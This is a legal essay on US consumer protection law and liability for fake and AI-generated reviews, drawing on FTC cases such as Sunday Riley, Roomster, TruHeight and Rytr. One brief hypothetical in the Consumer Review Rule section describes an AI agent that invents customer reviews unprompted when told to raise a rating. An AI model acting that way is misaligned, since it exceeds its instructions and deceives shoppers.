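# Consumer protection law as a template for liability when AI systems deceive

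## Deception law and the parties to a fake endorsement

Consumer protection law governs how businesses deal with the people who buy from them. In the United States, its central statute is the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914. Section 5 bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce. Congress widened the section in 1938 to protect consumers as well as competitors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces it. The United Kingdom and the European Union have comparable bans.

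Regulators have long used consumer protection laws against fabricated endorsements, meaning reviews, testimonials, ratings or follower counts that do not reflect a real person's experience or opinion. They have also used them against astroturfing, in which an interested party organises support and presents it as the independent views of many people. These schemes usually involve several businesses. One gains sales, another displays the endorsements to the public, and someone else may have supplied the software or labour that produced them. Regulators and courts have had to decide which of them is liable, and on what proof. The same question arises with AI systems, because they can produce convincing text in any quantity and companies now use them to answer customers directly.

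### The supplement example

Suppose a company sells a supplement advertised as a sleep aid. It subscribes to an AI writing tool, uses it to generate 500 five-star reviews, and posts them on an online marketplace under invented customer names. The marketplace's own AI feature condenses each product's reviews into a short paragraph. Shoppers who open the page now read that the supplement works, in a summary placed above the reviews under the marketplace's own heading.

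The supplement company is the seller, the business whose product the endorsements promote. The company behind the writing tool is a tool provider. It supplies software that others can use to produce deceptive content, but it did not post the reviews or sell the shopper anything. The marketplace acts as a platform when it displays reviews that others supply. It is also a deployer, a company that puts an AI model to use with customers, because the summary is its own product. Another company, the developer, may have built the model underlying the writing tool or the summary, and it may not know the supplement exists.

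### The test for deception

The FTC (1983) set out its test in a Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congress that drew together decades of earlier cases. Two commissioners dissented, but the statement has lasted, and an outline for advertising lawyers by the ANA (2025), the US advertisers' association, records that a federal appeals court cited it with approval in *Kraft v. FTC* (1992). An act is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

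- there is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
- it would mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- it is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The seller's 500 reviews easily meet the first condition. Each one expressly claims that the supplement works and implies that a customer tried it. The reviews only have to be likely to mislead, so the FTC does not have to find a shopper who was fooled. The seller also cannot defend a star rating as only an opinion, because nobody holds the opinions in these reviews. Under the 1983 statement, the FTC can act against an opinion if the speaker does not honestly hold it, or if the claim misrepresents the speaker's qualifications or the basis for the opinion.

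The reasonable consumer standard protects advertisers from liability for absurd readings. The FTC's statement takes an example from a 1963 case: a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker who uses the name does not legally deceive them. A practice is still deceptive if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and if an advertisement has two reasonable meanings, one of them false, the seller is liable for the false one. If a seller targets a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. Small print often fails to correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Readers might likewise miss a faint "AI-generated" label under the marketplace's summary, and even if they saw it, it would not tell them that the reviews were fake.

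A defendant might hope to argue that the deception was not material. Christopher Mufarrige (2025), in *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, gave the example of a car's suspension. Most buyers do not know how it works, and knowing would not change what they buy, so silence about it does no harm, whereas silence about a hidden safety flaw would. Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, was arguing for restraint, but the supplement falls on the harmful side of his distinction. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims about health, safety or whether a product works, though a defendant may offer evidence to the contrary. It also treats materiality and injury as the same thing, reasoning that people who would have chosen differently without a false claim are likely to be harmed by it.

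The 1983 statement does promise extra caution with cheap, frequently bought products that consumers can easily judge, because a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to lie about them. A sleep supplement may be cheap and bought every month, but buyers can't easily tell whether it helped or they would have slept well anyway, so the prospect of repeat sales does little to deter the seller from lying.

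None of the three conditions concerns the seller's state of mind. The test looks at the effect on the shopper, and an honest mistake can mislead a shopper just as a lie can. Leaving out intent also makes sense given the remedy. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a free-market legal advocacy group, recounts that the 1914 act gave the FTC only one means of enforcement, an order to stop. Ordering an innocent company to stop is easier to justify than punishing it. Intent can still serve as evidence. The FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the advertiser intended it, and that a claim is material if the seller knew or should have known it was false. In the case of the marketplace's AI summary, the FTC would not have to prove that anyone at the marketplace meant to mislead shoppers, or that an AI model can have intentions.

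### The test for unfairness

Unfairness is a separate ground, which Congress defined by statute in 1994. Under section 45(n) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the FTC may declare a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid themselves and that benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh. The FTC may consider established public policy as evidence, but may not base its decision primarily on it.

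The unfairness test adds little to the case against the seller. Shoppers lose money, they cannot avoid a fake review that looks real, and the fakery benefits only the seller. The test is harder to meet against the tool provider, because the writing tool may save thousands of honest businesses time, and that benefit must be weighed against the harm from its misuse. The deception test requires no such weighing, but the tool provider made no claim to the shopper. A deception charge against it therefore needs a further doctrine, "means and instrumentalities", under which a company violates Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive the public.

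### Who enforces the law, and what they can obtain

A practice can be deceptive whether or not the defendant knew it was, but knowledge matters when the FTC asks for money. The FTC's overview of its powers (2025) describes several ways the agency can seek money, each with its own requirement.

| Route | Knowledge the FTC must prove | What the FTC can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative case under Section 5 | None | An order to cease and desist |
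| Suit for breach of a final order | None | Civil penalties, injunctions and other equitable relief |
| Suit for redress after an administrative order (Section 19) | That a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | Compensation for consumers |
| Penalty suit against an outsider to an earlier contested case | Actual knowledge that the practice is unlawful | Civil penalties |
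| Suit for breach of an FTC trade regulation rule | For penalties, actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied from the circumstances; for redress, none | Civil penalties and compensation for consumers |
| Direct suit in federal court (Section 13(b)) | None | An injunction |

The option in the last row used to be much more valuable to the FTC. An administrative case is slow because an administrative law judge hears it first, the losing side can appeal to the full Commission, and the company can then go to a federal court of appeals. Section 13(b) allows the FTC to skip these steps and ask a federal court for a permanent injunction. Over time, the FTC began asking for money in the same suits, and courts granted it. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* describes a consensus among the lower courts that they could do so, which broke only in 2019, when one appeals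 court reversed its own precedent.

The Supreme Court's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) ended the FTC's practice of using Section 13(b) to recover money for consumers. The FTC had sued Scott Tucker and his companies over deceptive payday loans, and the trial court had ordered them to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement (the surrender of unlawful gains). The justices unanimously reversed. They reasoned that Section 13(b) authorizes injunctions, which address future conduct rather than compensate for past conduct. Two years after Section 13(b), Congress had also enacted Section 19, which attached conditions to consumer redress. The Court thought Congress was very unlikely to have done this if the FTC could already obtain the same money without meeting those conditions. It added that if the remaining routes gave consumers too little redress, the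 FTC could ask Congress for more authority.

This helps defendants like the supplement seller. Under Section 5 alone, the FTC can have the reviews stopped. To recover shoppers' money, it must win an administrative order, wait for any appeals to finish, and then bring a second suit in which it proves that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest. That should not be difficult with 500 invented customers, but the process takes years, and the money may be gone by then. A first offence also normally carries no fine, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744*. The FTC can seek penalties when a company breaks an FTC rule or an existing order.

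Rules have therefore become more important since 2021. The FTC's Consumer Review Rule, in force since October 2024, bans fake reviews, and National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists it among the rules that carry penalties. The statute sets the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) raises to $53,088 for inflation. If a court counted each of the 500 reviews as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $26.5 million. A small seller would probably pay far less, because the court must consider culpability, past conduct, ability to pay and the effect on the business. Even so, the possibility of such a large penalty changes what a seller will agree to in a settlement.

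State attorneys general can also sue, under their own states' laws on unfair and deceptive practices, many of which resemble Section 5. They can typically seek injunctions, restitution and civil penalties, and *AMG* does not limit them because it interpreted only one section of a federal statute. The FTC and states also sue jointly, and Mufarrige's remarks cite recent cases with Nevada and with Utah. Shoppers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but most state consumer laws let them sue, usually for their own losses and sometimes for a multiple of those losses plus legal fees. The price of one bottle of pills rarely justifies a lawsuit, so in practice these claims depend on class actions. A rival supplement maker that loses sales can sue for false advertising under another federal statute, the Lanham Act.

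Authorities abroad have some stronger powers. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. In the European Union, national authorities enforce a common directive on unfair commercial practices. When they act jointly against an infringement that harms consumers across several member states, EU law requires the maximum fine to be at least 4 per cent of the company's turnover in the states concerned.

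### Why a consent order is weak precedent

In most FTC cases, the company signs a consent order, a settlement that binds it without a court ruling on the law. The company does not have to admit liability, but it gives up its right to judicial review. The FTC then takes public comments for thirty days and decides whether to make the order final. The Washington Legal Foundation finds that the agency has relied increasingly on such settlements over the past twenty to thirty years. Much of what people call the law of fake endorsements therefore consists of uncontested allegations.

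According to an older FTC operating manual, a litigated case produces an evidentiary record, findings and conclusions of law, while a consent order saves the time and expense of producing them. The FTC's complaint rests only on its "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law, and a company may sign a consent order because settling costs less than a defence. The appeals court in *Johnson Products Company v. Federal Trade Commission* quotes the Supreme Court's description of consent orders as negotiated under the pressure of threatened or pending litigation and having attributes of both contracts and decrees. Congress lets the FTC seek penalties from non-parties who knowingly repeat a practice it has condemned in a contested case, but the statute expressly excludes consent orders from that power.

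The fullest judicial discussion is in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), in which a hotel company argued that the FTC had never given fair notice of the computer security measures Section 5 required. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that where no FTC rule or contested decision is in play, judges interpret Section 5 for themselves, and a company is entitled only to fair notice of what the statute means. The legal news site JD Supra quotes a footnote in which the court agreed that the orders in the FTC's earlier settlements "were of little use" to Wyndham in working out what the law specifically required. But as the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy shows, the court also compared the allegations in the FTC's past complaints with Wyndham's conduct, and noted that courts regularly consider such material when they judge fair notice. So a settlement can warn a company that it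 is at risk, even though it cannot establish that the company's conduct is illegal.

The FTC can also undo a consent order if it decides that the public interest requires it. In December 2025 it undid its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, saying that its own complaint had failed to meet the requirements of the FTC Act. The Commission's membership had changed since the order, though the statute had not, and Mufarrige had already criticised the previous leadership for "backdoor-legislating through settlement".

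### Who should be liable for the 500 reviews

Hardly anyone disputes that the seller is liable, but there is disagreement about who else should be. Rytr has become the test case for the tool provider. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025), the 2024 complaint alleged that the "likely only use" of the product's review-writing feature was to help subscribers post fake reviews in volume. On that view, a company that builds a tool for fabricating endorsements should be liable for what the tool produces. The two commissioners who set the order aside thought that a possibility of misuse is not a violation. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the reversal as a shift in focus from the technology to the conduct of whoever publishes the fakes.

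Others would put more of the burden on the marketplace, which profits from the sales and is better placed than any shopper to notice 500 glowing reviews from new accounts. Its main defence is Section 230, a US statute that shields online services from being treated as the publisher of content others provide. The summary complicates that defence because no outside reviewer wrote it. One answer is to treat whatever an AI system tells customers as a statement by the company that deployed it. The marketplace would then have made a false health claim itself, though in good faith and on bad evidence. The liability of the developer and the tool provider depends largely on how much a supplier must know about its customers' fraud before it shares the blame. Some critics consider the framework too narrow because it covers deception in commerce, and AI systems can also deceive people who are not buying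 anything.

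## Holding the seller responsible

The simplest view is that the supplement company should be liable for the 500 reviews because it ordered them, and that regulators should pursue other businesses only if they joined in the fraud. This view is much older than AI writing tools, and most past enforcement fits it.

The first reason to hold the seller responsible is that the seller, here the supplement company, keeps the profit on every bottle the fake reviews help to sell. The tool provider earns the same subscription whether its customer writes honest copy or invents reviewers, and the marketplace would also earn a commission if the shopper bought a rival's sleep aid. If a regulator takes away the seller's profit, nobody has much reason to commission the reviews.

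The seller also runs the campaign. It decides how many reviews to post, what they claim and which names to put on them, and it can stop at any time. It is usually best able to check whether the reviews are true. Its order records show whether a reviewer bought the pills, and it should already have any evidence that they work. The tool provider sees only a request for text. The marketplace may know that an account bought a bottle, but not that the seller refunded the price in return for a five-star review.

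Seller liability is also easy for honest businesses to comply with, since they only have to avoid faking customer reviews. If the law made tool providers and marketplaces police everyone who uses them, it would burden some people who had done nothing wrong, including real reviewers whose posts a filter removed by mistake. That is a good reason to start with the seller, but it doesn't settle whether tool providers and marketplaces should be liable too.

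### How an advertiser answers for its endorsers

Since the 1970s, the FTC's guidance for advertisers has rejected a seller's excuse that somebody else wrote the reviews. The guidance now appears in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, as *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually known as the Endorsement Guides. The Guides define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser only has to appear to be a person, so an invented customer counts as an endorser.

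An advertiser may not say through an endorser what it could not lawfully say itself. Under the text in the eCFR, advertisers can be liable for misleading or unsubstantiated statements made through endorsements, and for failing to disclose a connection that the audience would not expect, such as a payment or a family tie. If an advertisement represents that the endorser uses the product, the endorser must have been a genuine user when giving the endorsement, and the advertiser may keep running the advertisement only while it has good reason to believe the endorser still uses the product. The supplement company could not meet that condition for any of its 500 customers.

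Both an advertiser and its endorser can be liable for an unsupported claim. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) gives the example of a doctor who states in a drug advertisement that the product will safely lower cholesterol by 50 points, but who has seen only letters from satisfied customers or a study in rodents. The advertiser and the doctor would both be liable. In another example, a company sends a blogger a skin lotion to review, and the blogger writes that it cures eczema. The company never made that claim or asked the blogger to make it, but it can still be liable because it chose to advertise through someone whose words it did not control.

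The FTC advises advertisers to tell endorsers what they may say, monitor what they say, and act when something goes wrong. It does not expect advertisers to read every post before it appears. An advertiser that follows this advice can still be liable, but the FTC is less likely to bring a case.

An important weakness of the Guides is that they are only the FTC's interpretation of Section 5, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from them. The FTC still has to prove deception in each case, and a first offence carries no fine. National Law Review's *FTC Warns 10 Companies to Comply with the Consumer Review Rule* (2026) contrasts the Guides with the later rule on this point. The Guides were all the FTC had for most of the period when online reviews became important to shoppers.

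### Sellers who wrote or bought their own reviews

State law offered another route. In September 2013 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, announced the results of Operation Clean Turf, a year-long undercover investigation into fake reviews. Investigators posed as the owner of a Brooklyn yogurt shop and called companies that sold search engine optimisation, which moves clients up the search results, to ask for help with bad reviews. Some of the companies offered to write good reviews and post them on Yelp, Google and similar sites. The investigators found that these firms disguised their internet addresses, kept large numbers of false profiles, and paid freelance writers in places such as the Philippines, Bangladesh and Eastern Europe $1 to $10 a review.

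Nineteen companies signed settlements. Some had supplied reviews, and others had bought them or told their own staff to write them. The attorney general applied ordinary state law on deceptive practices and false advertising to this astroturfing. Together the companies paid more than $350,000, with individual penalties from $2,500 to just under $100,000. Those are modest sums for nineteen businesses, but the attorney general could hold both buyers and writers responsible without a new statute.

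The FTC's case against Sunday Riley, a skincare company, involved no outside supplier. According to the FTC's 2019 complaint, the company's managers, including Riley herself, posted reviews of its products under false names on the website of the retailer Sephora between 2015 and 2017, and asked other employees to do the same. After Sephora removed some of the reviews, staff suspected that it had recognised their internet address, so the company bought a service to hide the address. Riley sent employees step-by-step instructions for creating new identities. She told them to leave five stars and to mark critical reviews as unhelpful, in the hope that Sephora would remove those reviews.

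The FTC alleged that the company had deceived shoppers both by presenting the reviews as the opinions of ordinary customers and by hiding who wrote them. It is hard to think of a clearer case, since the chief executive had given instructions in writing. Yet the settlement required no payment and only forbade the company to do the same thing again. Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting that a company could be caught faking its reviews and still keep everything it had earned.

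### Suppliers who faked popularity by hand

The FTC announced a settlement with Devumi, a Florida company that sold followers, views and likes, on the same day as the Sunday Riley settlement. Devumi had filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers. The buyers included actors, athletes, speakers and law firm partners. It also sold fake YouTube views and subscribers, and fake LinkedIn followers to people in marketing and finance.

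Devumi sold fake followers to people who wanted them, so its customers were not deceived. The people misled were those who later judged an actor's fame or an adviser's standing by the numbers on a profile. The FTC therefore relied on the "means and instrumentalities" theory, alleging that Devumi had given its customers the means to deceive others. The court order banned Devumi and its owner, German Calas, from the business and imposed a judgment of $2.5 million, about what the FTC alleged Calas had taken out of the company. Calas had to pay $250,000 of it, and the order suspended the rest.

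The other supplier was Jonathan Martinez, who traded as AppWinn. In August 2022 the FTC and six states sued Roomster, a website and app for finding rooms and flatmates, and its two owners. They alleged that Roomster charged people for access to listings that were often fake, and drew them in with tens of thousands of fake four- and five-star reviews in the app stores. Martinez, who had sold Roomster the reviews, settled at once for $100,000. The settlement also required him to stop selling reviews, cooperate against Roomster, and tell Apple and Google which reviews were false. Roomster and its owners settled a year later. The order imposed $36.2 million in monetary relief and $10.9 million in civil penalties payable to the states, and suspended all but $1.6 million because the defendants could not pay.

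So people who make the deceptive material by hand cannot escape liability because they never dealt with the public. Both of these suppliers were easy cases, though. Devumi's product had no honest use, since fake followers can only mislead people about how many followers an account has. Martinez delivered finished reviews from accounts that did not belong to Roomster's customers. Neither supplier could plausibly claim not to have foreseen how the buyer would use the product. A company that sells a general writing tool is in a different position, because most of what its customers write may be honest and the company may never see it.

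The FTC also appears to have treated Roomster, the seller, as the main beneficiary of the fraud and Martinez, its supplier, as a participant. The judgment against Roomster was several hundred times what Martinez agreed to pay, and the settlement made Martinez a source of evidence against Roomster.

### What the Consumer Review Rule prohibits

These cases exposed the gap that the Supreme Court widened in 2021, when it stopped the FTC from recovering money directly under Section 13(b). The FTC proposed a rule on fake reviews in July 2023 and published the final version as the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). The FTC approved it 5–0 and it took effect on October 21, 2024, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). Much of what the rule bans was already deceptive under Section 5. The main change is that a seller can now face civil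 penalties for a first offence.

The state of mind the rule requires varies by violation. In the table, "should have known" means that the facts gave the business reason to know, whether or not it actually knew.

| Section | What it bans | State of mind required for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 465.2(a) | Writing, creating or selling a review or testimonial that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, used the product, or had the experience described | None |
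| 465.2(b) | Buying such a review of the business's own products, or spreading such a testimonial about them | Knew or should have known it was false |
| 465.2(c) | Getting such a review from managers, staff, agents or their close relatives, to post on another company's site | Knew or should have known it was false |
| 465.4 | Paying for, or otherwise rewarding, reviews on condition that they are positive, or that they are negative | None |
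| 465.5 | Reviews and testimonials by insiders who do not clearly disclose the connection | None for an officer or manager who writes one; a business that spreads an insider's testimonial must have known, or had reason to know, of the connection |
| 465.6 | Presenting a site the business controls as a source of independent reviews of a category that includes its own products | None |
| 465.7(a) | Using groundless legal threats, physical threats, intimidation or false public accusations to suppress a negative review | For an accusation, knowledge that it was false or reckless disregard of the truth; none stated for threats |
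| 465.7(b) | Claiming that the reviews on display are all or most of those submitted, while suppressing some for being negative | None |
| 465.8 | Selling or buying fake followers, views and similar signs of influence, for commercial use | Knew or should have known they were fake |

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026), filed against the home repair company Premium Home Service, sets out the three parts of section 465.2. It makes sense that they treat knowledge differently. Whoever writes a review under an invented name knows that the customer is invented, so requiring proof of knowledge would only create work for the FTC. A business that buys reviews might have been cheated by an agency that promised to collect real ones. Someone who pays for a promotional campaign and receives bot followers could be cheated in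 the same way. JD Supra's *5 Star Analysis FTC Investigating Fake Google + Yelp Reviews* notes that the ban covers a buyer of followers only if the buyer knew or should have known that they were fake.

Where the table lists "None", the FTC must still meet the usual knowledge requirement for civil penalties, so an honest mistake can break the rule without leading to a fine.

The rule has no section 465.3 because the FTC dropped the ban it had planned to put there, on moving reviews from one product to another. A business may still reward customers for reviews if it does not ask for a particular opinion, although hiding the reward could be deceptive under Section 5. The rule imposes no general duty on influencers to disclose their sponsors. It also gives consumers no right to sue, according to the FTC's questions and answers.

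The rule has no separate category for AI-written reviews and does not need one. Everything-PR lists them under section 465.2, where the test is whether the reviewer exists, used the product, and had the experience described, regardless of who or what wrote the review. The supplement company created 500 reviews by 500 people who do not exist, so it broke section 465.2(a), as it would have if its staff had written them. If it had hired a marketing agency that generated the reviews with AI, the agency would have created and sold them, and the supplement company would be a buyer, liable if it should have known they were fake. An offer of 500 positive reviews within days would give most buyers reason to suspect that.

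A real customer may use AI without breaking the rule. Someone who has taken the pills for a month can ask a chatbot to turn a few notes into a paragraph, provided the paragraph describes what happened. If the chatbot falsely adds that the customer now falls asleep within ten minutes, the review misrepresents the customer's experience. The rule is harder to apply to automated marketing. Suppose the supplement company tells an AI agent to improve its rating, and the agent writes reviews from invented customers without being asked to. The wording of section 465.2(a) suggests a violation, since the company's own software created the reviews and the provision does not mention knowledge. Penalties would depend on whether the company had reason to expect fake reviews.

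### Enforcement of the rule so far

The FTC has been slow to use the rule. It cited the rule in its case against Growth Cave, which sold courses on starting an online business, but that case was mainly about false promises of income. On December 22, 2025, the FTC announced that its staff had written to ten companies about possible violations. Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025) describes the letters as the first enforcement sweep.

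The letters imposed no fine. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) asks the recipient to reply within five business days, name the person in charge of its review policies, and describe what it will do to comply. The agency did not publish the recipients' names. Near Media's *5-Star Fraud* identifies law firms and property managers among them, and notes that it took a freedom of information request to learn who the recipients were and what the FTC suspected. By its account, the firms had to write a plan, try to get the offending reviews removed, and promise not to repeat the conduct. A private letter may well be enough for a business that misunderstood the rule, but other businesses learn little from it.

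A more substantial case followed in April 2026, against Vanilla Chip, a Nevada company trading as TruHeight. It sold supplements that it claimed would help children and teenagers grow taller. The FTC alleged that the company had no adequate scientific evidence for this, and that its employees had written several thousand five-star reviews that appeared on its website as customers' own. Mondaq's *It's a Tall Tale* reports that one described a growth spurt of twelve inches in six months. The company also gave customers free or discounted products in return for five-star reviews, and used bots with fake profiles to post software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages.

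The FTC charged the company and its two owners, Eden Stelmach and Justin Rapoport, under both Section 5 and the rule. The settlement imposed a $4 million judgment. They had to pay $750,000, and the FTC reports that the final order suspended the rest because they could not afford it. The order also bars them from misrepresenting reviewers, buying reviews on the condition that they express a particular opinion, and making health claims without competent scientific evidence. Stelmach told NutraIngredients that the company had cooperated fully and would not appeal (*FTC order in TruHeight case signals scrutiny of height claims*, 2026).

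TruHeight is the closest case so far to the supplement example, and the bot comments make it closer still, because software wrote those endorsements and the FTC charged the business that used it. The case is less useful as a guide to penalties for fake reviews, because the judgment also covered false health claims made to parents. Its timing limits it further, since the reviews stayed on the website until at least November 2024, only weeks after the rule took effect. Nelson Mullins' *Seeing Stars* notes that the complaint specifically identifies conduct after the rule's effective date. Because the company settled, no court has ruled on how the rule applies to that conduct.

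The case against Premium Home Service may go further. In May 2026, the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, and the Illinois attorney general sued the company and its owner, Yosef Bernath, alleging that the Chicago-area business posed as thousands of local electricians, plumbers and heating engineers, using more than 7,600 telephone numbers across the country. One of its supposed offices was at the site of a fountain in a town square. The company allegedly took tens of millions of dollars from well over 100,000 customers, many of whom complained that the repairs were poor or that nobody came.

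The scheme depended on fake reviews. The complaint describes a customer called "Lance Smith" who, in about January 2024, gave five stars to 29 electrical contractors in different cities, all invented by the company. Several of the reviews used almost the same words, and in one case the contractor's reply thanked "James". Other reviewers used photographs of real people, including a university professor. Of 42 reviews of a supposed Pennsylvania duct cleaner, 16 came from accounts with email addresses in Peru, Thailand or Kenya. The FTC says the company used such reviews to dilute genuine one-star ratings. After one customer posted a warning, a handful of new five-star reviews appeared above it.

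The evidence in this case includes the seller's own records. Investigators searched the company's customer database for Lance Smith and found nobody by that name. The company also admitted that it used outside firms to write or change reviews and knew that some of the reviews did not come from real customers. This admission matters because the rule holds a buyer of reviews liable for what it knew or should have known. The plaintiffs add that the company continued after the FTC formally demanded information in February 2024, which would make it hard to claim ignorance from then on.

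The dated reviews quoted in the complaint are from around January 2024, nine months before the review rule took effect. Section 5 covers them, but the rule's penalties do not, so to win those penalties the plaintiffs will have to prove that the fakery continued after October 2024. They have also charged the company under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law that bans obtaining people's bank or card details through false statements, arguing that the fake reviews helped persuade callers to hand over their card numbers. That law has been in force since 1999 and gives the FTC the same remedies it has when a company breaks one of its rules, so it may cover conduct from before the review rule took effect. Illinois is seeking its own penalties of $50,000 for each deceptive act, and another $50,000 for each one committed with intent to defraud.

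**Digital Forensics.** In October 2026 a federal court temporarily halted Digital Forensics' business, according to the FTC (2026). The company sold help to people being blackmailed with intimate images, and the FTC alleges that it took at least $60 million for services it mostly did not provide. Reviews are a smaller part of the case, which is still pending. According to Radar Digital's *FTC accuses Digital Forensics of US$ 60 million fraud* (2026), the company displayed a five-star rating based on 3,542 reviews, some of which the FTC considers fabricated. Smalley's *FTC: Company netted at least $60 million* (2026) recounts allegations that the company paid Uber drivers to post testimonials with staged photographs and told customers they had to remove their bad reviews to get a partial refund.

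**SHEIN.** The largest sum came in November 2026, when the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million. According to *Did you order from Shein?* (Richards, 2026), SHEIN allegedly approved four- and five-star reviews automatically if they contained certain helpful words, while delaying or blocking lower-rated reviews with the same words. It also allegedly suppressed reviews from shoppers who had returned items. Other allegations concerned late deliveries, scarce customer service, supplier audits and the origin of its cotton. *Shopped at Shein?* (Hooke, 2026) quotes a lawyer who said the case focused on orders that arrived late or not at all. SHEIN admits nothing, and a judge still has to approve the settlement.

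Fashion Nova's settlement is a better indication than SHEIN's $100 million of what a company might pay for manipulating reviews, because that case was only about reviews. Fashion Nova, another clothing retailer, agreed in 2022 to pay $4.2 million over an FTC allegation that it had held back reviews of fewer than four stars. SHEIN's alleged offence was also hiding real opinions, not inventing false ones.

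### The penalty ceiling and the sums actually paid

Everything-PR still gave $53,088 per violation as the current maximum in October 2026. With each of the supplement company's reviews counted separately, the exact ceiling is therefore:

500 × $53,088 = $26,544,000

If the company had uploaded all 500 reviews in one batch, it might argue that it committed only one violation, with a maximum penalty of $53,088. That argument seems weak, since section 465.2 refers to "a consumer review" and each of these reviews misrepresents a different person.

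No fake-review case described here has produced a payment anywhere near that ceiling.

| Case | Conduct | Judgment or agreed sum | Amount to be paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Clean Turf (2013) | Buying, writing and selling fake reviews | Over $350,000 from 19 companies | The same |
| Sunday Riley (2019) | Staff reviews under false names | None | Nothing |
| Devumi (2019) | Selling fake followers and views | $2.5 million | $250,000 |
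| Martinez, trading as AppWinn (2022) | Selling fake app reviews | $100,000 | The same |
| Roomster (2023) | Buying fake app reviews; fake listings | $47.1 million | $1.6 million |
| TruHeight (2026) | Staff, incentivised and bot endorsements; false health claims | $4 million | $750,000 |

TruHeight had several thousand fake reviews, compared with the supplement company's 500, but it paid less than 3 per cent of the supplement company's theoretical maximum penalty. Roomster paid $1.6 million, part of it for fake listings. If it bought 20,000 reviews, the full sum comes to $80 a review.

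The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FTC. All the cases before TruHeight concerned conduct that predated the rule, so the agency could not have sought the rule's penalties in any of them, and the conduct in TruHeight barely overlapped with the rule. In three of the six cases, the defendants also paid much less than the judgment because they had little money, and a higher penalty ceiling would not change that. A solvent seller that faked its reviews throughout 2026 would face a much greater risk than Sunday Riley did. Until a court sets a penalty under the rule, though, the FTC can use the $26.5 million mainly as a threat in negotiations.

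### Sellers who are anonymous, abroad or insolvent

Critics of this approach point out that the seller may be impossible to find, beyond the reach of American courts, or broke. A company that sells pills through a marketplace under a made-up brand could be all three.

Anonymity is the easiest of these to deal with, because a seller has to collect its money somewhere. Premium Home Service used thousands of false names, but investigators still traced them to one company and one owner, who signed on its bank accounts. The federal INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, also requires online marketplaces to collect and verify the bank, tax and contact details of third-party sellers that make at least 200 sales worth $5,000 in total over a year. Marketplaces must also show shoppers the names and addresses of those that sell $20,000 or more a year. The first enforcement action, described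 in McDermott's *FTC settles first INFORM Consumers Act case over online marketplace disclosure violations* (2025), was against the Chinese platform Temu. Reed Smith's *FTC enforcement action against Temu underscores importance of INFORM Consumers Act* reports that Temu had allegedly failed to show the details of such sellers in every version of its service, and that it paid a $2 million penalty. The Act makes sellers easier to find, but only by giving some of the work to the platform, and a seller can stay below the thresholds by opening several small accounts.

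Distance matters less when the seller is a large company. The FTC Act covers foreign conduct that causes reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States. The FTC sued three SHEIN companies in a California federal court, and SHEIN, which has its headquarters in Singapore, agreed to pay within 30 days of court approval. SHEIN ships nearly a million packages a day to American customers and could hardly have given up that business. A small exporter with a marketplace account and no American assets has much less to lose. A court may be able to freeze any money the marketplace or a payment company still holds for it, but the rest will probably be impossible to recover.

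Insolvency is more common in the record, as the suspended judgments show. The FTC tries to limit the problem by suing owners as well as companies, as it did in the Devumi, Roomster, TruHeight and Premium Home Service cases. Its settlements usually make the full judgment payable if the defendants lied about their finances. It can also ask a court to stop a business before trial, while some money may be left, as it did with Digital Forensics. An injunction works whether or not the defendant can pay, and an owner who ignores one risks being held in contempt.

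These answers are better at stopping sellers than at compensating shoppers. If the supplement company has an American owner, the FTC can probably identify that person, halt the reviews and recover something. If it is a small overseas trader that can abandon one brand and start another the next week, a judgment against it may be worth very little. The only businesses left to pursue are then the marketplace and the company that supplied the writing tool.

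## Holding the maker of the writing tool responsible

The FTC has brought only one case that directly tested whether the maker of an AI writing tool is liable for fake reviews. It charged Rytr in September 2024, agreed to a settlement that banned Rytr's review-writing feature, and cancelled the settlement in December 2025. No court considered the case. But the commissioners were arguing about a doctrine that courts have applied for a century, and the older decisions show how much of the case might have survived in court.

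### What Rytr's software wrote

The FTC's *Complaint* describes an online writing assistant with 43 "use cases", including emails, blogs, story plots and, from April 2021, "Testimonial & Review". Free accounts could use all of them, up to a limit. Subscribers got 100,000 characters for $9 a month, or unlimited characters for $29. The whole service earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023.

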